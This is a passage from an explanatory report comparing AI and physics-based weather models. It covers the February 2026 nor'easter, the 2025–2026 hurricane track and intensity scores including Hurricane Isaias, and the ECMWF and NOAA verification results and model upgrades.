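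WeatherBug's snow forecast for the Midwest was generally 50 to 100 miles too far south, about the distance that separated heavy snow from flurries in February. FOX Weather, which put the snow farther north than most other forecasters, did well in both the Midwest and the Northeast.

These results can't show whether AI or physics-based models did better, because each provider combines several models with its own methods and judgement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026) reported that National Weather Service forecasters had access to NOAA's single AI forecast, its AI ensemble and its hybrid ensemble. But the article came out as the storm was arriving, too early to judge how accurate those forecasts were.

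The cold that came with the storm provides a little evidence about forecasts made weeks ahead. ECMWF runs a contest for such forecasts, and its *DJF Awards presentation* (2026) includes the North American cold spell of 19–25 January as a case study. An entry called AIFShera scored relatively well on that cold spell and on two others in Europe and Asia. For the winter as a whole, however, ECMWF concluded that AI methods still needed development before they could significantly outperform the IFS at this range. The case study scored forecasts of weekly average temperature, so it does not show whether any model correctly predicted where the snow would fall.

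### The storm forecast for early March 2026

Bloomberg reported on 24 February, in a story that Carrier Management reprinted, that the GFS and IFS showed a greater threat of another Northeast storm in early March than a European AI model did.

This case could be a useful test because Bloomberg published the forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so nobody could have chosen it to favour one side. But the article gives no snowfall amounts, probabilities or exact area. The case can't count for or against AI until someone checks the model runs and what fell in the first days of March.

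Even with that check, a single storm would be weak evidence about which model forecasts better. Suppose the AI model gave a 20% chance of a major storm and the physics-based models gave 40%. If no storm came, the AI model would have given that outcome an 80% chance and the others 60%, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1 in the AI model's favour. If the storm came, the ratio would be 2 to 1 in favour of the physics-based models.

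### How forecasting a hurricane differs

Hurricanes provide far more data, but they test a different skill. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency that issues official hurricane forecasts, scores a forecast only if the storm was already a tropical cyclone when the forecast started and was still one at the time being predicted. The scores therefore don't penalize a model for failing to predict that a storm will form, or for predicting a storm that never forms.

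Under the same rule, scoring of the February blizzard would have started on Sunday 22 February, when the coastal low formed, and would have left out the whole week in which the models disagreed.

Nor'easters also differ physically from hurricanes. Winds over a much larger area steer a hurricane, so a model can predict its track well without getting the storm's core right. In a nor'easter, the same trough in the jet stream helps create, deepen and steer the storm, so a model that gets the trough wrong may also get the storm's formation, strength and track wrong. The model must also predict how much water falls and whether the air is cold enough for snow.

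A hurricane's most destructive winds are close to its centre, in an area too small for a grid with 28-kilometre cells to represent well. A nor'easter's strong winds and heavy snow cover a much wider area. A coarse AI model could therefore forecast hurricane intensity poorly and still forecast a nor'easter's pressure and wind reasonably well, though not its narrow snow bands.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

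The 2025 season was the first in which the NHC used AI models in its daily forecasting. The table shows average track errors from the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's centre, here in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 miles). The Google DeepMind forecast is the average of an AI ensemble. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and records of past storms.

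| Region and lead time | NHC official forecast | Google DeepMind | IFS | GFS | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31 | 26 | 38 | 46 | 89 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81 | 67 | 103 | 129 | 294 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 169 | 173 | 175 | 362 | 429 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27 | 28 | 35 | 30 | 72 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 53 | 45 | 71 | 78 | 231 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 112 | 87 | 136 | 159 | 404 |

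Three days ahead in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was about half the GFS's and 35% smaller than the IFS's. The IFS had an average error of 65 nautical miles two days ahead, so DeepMind's three-day forecasts were roughly as accurate as the IFS's two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) reported a similar result from its own tests of WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 and 2024, with an average gain of more than 24 hours over other leading models.

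DeepMind's advantage over the IFS differed between the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, their five-day forecasts were almost equally good, while in the eastern Pacific DeepMind's five-day forecasts were better than the IFS's four-day ones. The five-day averages come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these were made a few hours apart for the same storm, so a few storms can have a large effect on the averages.

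Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that AIFS forecast hurricane tracks more accurately than the IFS in 2025, and that it had smaller errors across the Atlantic and Pacific than the NHC's official forecast.

The GFS results help explain why forecasters doubted that model in February. The NHC measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

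skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For five-day Atlantic forecasts, this gives about 60% for DeepMind, 59% for the IFS and 16% for the GFS. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, was one of the GFS's worst failures. A hurricane specialist quoted in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* put the model's average five-day error for that storm at more than 500 miles and said it kept forecasting a turn out to sea that never happened. In a presentation on the season, NOAA ranked DeepMind as the best model for Melissa, about level with the official forecast or slightly better.

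Four months later, the same version of the GFS gave the earliest steady warning of the blizzard. Its forecasts for Melissa had been just as persistent, but they were wrong. The GFS also looks worse in the 2025 Atlantic season alone than it does over a longer period. Cangialosi and colleagues found that its Atlantic track forecasts over the 2023 to 2025 seasons were close to those of several other physics-based models.

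Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind still had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Its five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. These figures are preliminary. They exclude the IFS and AIFS, and they include no Atlantic hurricanes because the first of the season did not form until October.

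For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in early September, DeepMind had much smaller track errors than any other model or the NHC, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. The NHC deliberately accepts slightly less accuracy to avoid such jumps, since people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. New York's forecasters raised their snowfall forecasts gradually in February for a similar reason.

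### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 hurricane on 9 October 2026. Meszaros (2026) reported for NPR, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Panhandle from the start. More than three days ahead, DeepMind's model also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

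*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) described a preliminary comparison by HurriLab, a weather technology company. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which works much like the fair version of the CRPS but uses distances on a map.

| Rank for Isaias's track | Ensemble | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google DeepMind (several versions, nearly tied) | AI |
| 2 | AIFS ensemble | AI |
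| 3 | AIGEFS (NOAA) | AI |
| Well behind | IFS ensemble and GEFS | Physics-based |

For Isaias, both centres' AI ensembles beat both physics-based ones by a wide margin. Each centre's AI ensemble starts from much the same data as its physics-based one, so the difference probably came from the models. In February, Friday's single forecasts differed by forecasting centre rather than by type of model.

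Isaias is only one storm, and it was an unusually bad one for the physics-based ensembles, whose track errors were more than double the five-year average. HurriLab's founder also has some stake in the result, because he led the introduction of AI models at the NHC before starting the company. But DeepMind's success with Isaias fits two seasons of results for many storms, so it is less likely to be luck than the GFS's success in February.

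### Hurricane intensity

AI models differ much more on intensity than on track. The table shows the 2025 average errors in predicted maximum wind, in knots, from Cangialosi and colleagues. HAFS-A is one version of HAFS, NOAA's physics-based hurricane model. The baseline is again a simple statistical forecast.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
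|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 14.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| HAFS-A | 16.2 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| GFS | 25.8 | 32.2 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| IFS | 29.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Baseline | 31.0 | 37.3 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

DeepMind matched the official forecast three days ahead in the Atlantic, but it was less accurate in the eastern Pacific, where HAFS-A was clearly better five days ahead. In 2026, DeepMind's intensity forecasts were again about as accurate as the official ones through early September, but a method that blends several models and corrects their known errors was the most accurate. For Isaias, the NHC's blended intensity forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's.

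In forecasting hurricane intensity, the IFS barely beat the baseline in the Atlantic and did worse than it in the eastern Pacific. A physics-based model can thus be as unreliable on intensity as a poor AI model.

Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the winds AIFS predicted for 2025 storms were almost 29 knots too weak on average. They attribute this to its coarse grid and its training on single forecasts, which smooths out the strongest winds. To correct the error, they trained a second AI system on cyclones from 2016 to 2024. It uses the AIFS forecast of a storm and its surroundings to estimate the error in the predicted intensity.

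On the 2025 storms, which were not in the system's training data, the correction cut the average wind error by about two-thirds, to around 11 knots. That error was statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model. For storms that strengthened very quickly, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23. Because the correction removed so much of the error, most of it must have come from AIFS consistently forecasting winds that were too weak, which is much easier to correct than errors that vary unpredictably from storm to storm.

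A similar correction for snowstorms would be harder to build because there are far fewer strong nor'easters than tropical cyclones to learn from. It also would not fix a forecast that put the storm in the wrong place.

The newer AI ensembles also have different strengths. Chalumeau and colleagues compared GenCast with NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 on cyclones from 2021 to 2023, using versions of both trained only on ERA5. GenCast gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for 68% of storms, and FourCastNet 3 did so for 58%. GenCast was also 3–5% better on an overall score for the weather around each cyclone. However, FourCastNet 3 had a smaller error in peak winds for about the first six days.

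### Routine scores and the 2026 upgrade

Forecasting centres also score their models every day. This avoids the problem of choosing cases afterwards, but the scores mostly reflect ordinary weather.

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that, by ECMWF's scores, AIFS's precipitation forecasts several days ahead were about 10% better than the IFS's, a gain of half a day to a day in lead time. AIFS also made fewer large temperature errors, especially in calm winter weather. But ECMWF's advisory committee noted that the skill of AIFS and several other AI models had fallen slightly over the previous 12 months. One possible cause is that AIFS was trained on analyses up to 2022, and ECMWF has since changed the system that produces them.

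NOAA has published less detail. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, report that AIGFS had a significantly better anomaly correlation than the GFS for the height of pressure surfaces, a measure of how well a model predicts ridges and troughs. It also had a smaller temperature bias over the United States. Their summary doesn't give the size of these gains or draw a conclusion about precipitation. A model can also have a better anomaly correlation and still forecast storms that are too weak. NOAA began its regular operational scoring of AIGFS on 16 June 2026, almost four months after the blizzard.

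AIFS v2, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026, predicts ocean waves and the share of the ground covered by snow. ECMWF (2026) reports that its snow-cover forecasts are closer to observations than those of the new IFS. However, a model can predict snow cover correctly without predicting whether 8 inches of snow fell or 20.

The reduction in smoothing matters more for storms. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the new single-forecast version predicts more variable, less blurred weather than the old one. This slightly worsened its scores for squared error and anomaly correlation, but the researchers considered the forecasts more useful.

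The upgrade also showed how much an AI model depends on the physics-based system that supplies its starting state. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* (ECMWF *Newsletter No. 187*, 2026) that near-surface temperature errors rose by up to 20% when they started the old AIFS from the new IFS analysis. They removed most of this increase by adding several months of the new system's trial data to the training data. Problems remained in the Arctic, where the trial data included little winter sea ice.

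The new IFS has revised rules for clouds and showers, which ECMWF expects will make its forecasts of heavy showers moving from sea to land more realistic. It's unclear whether this would have made its blizzard forecasts less dry. Chantry and colleagues have already compared the old and new versions of AIFS on forecasts from January to March 2026, which included the blizzard, but they published only average scores. Maps of the forecasts from 17 to 20 February would show whether the less blurred version put more snow on New York.
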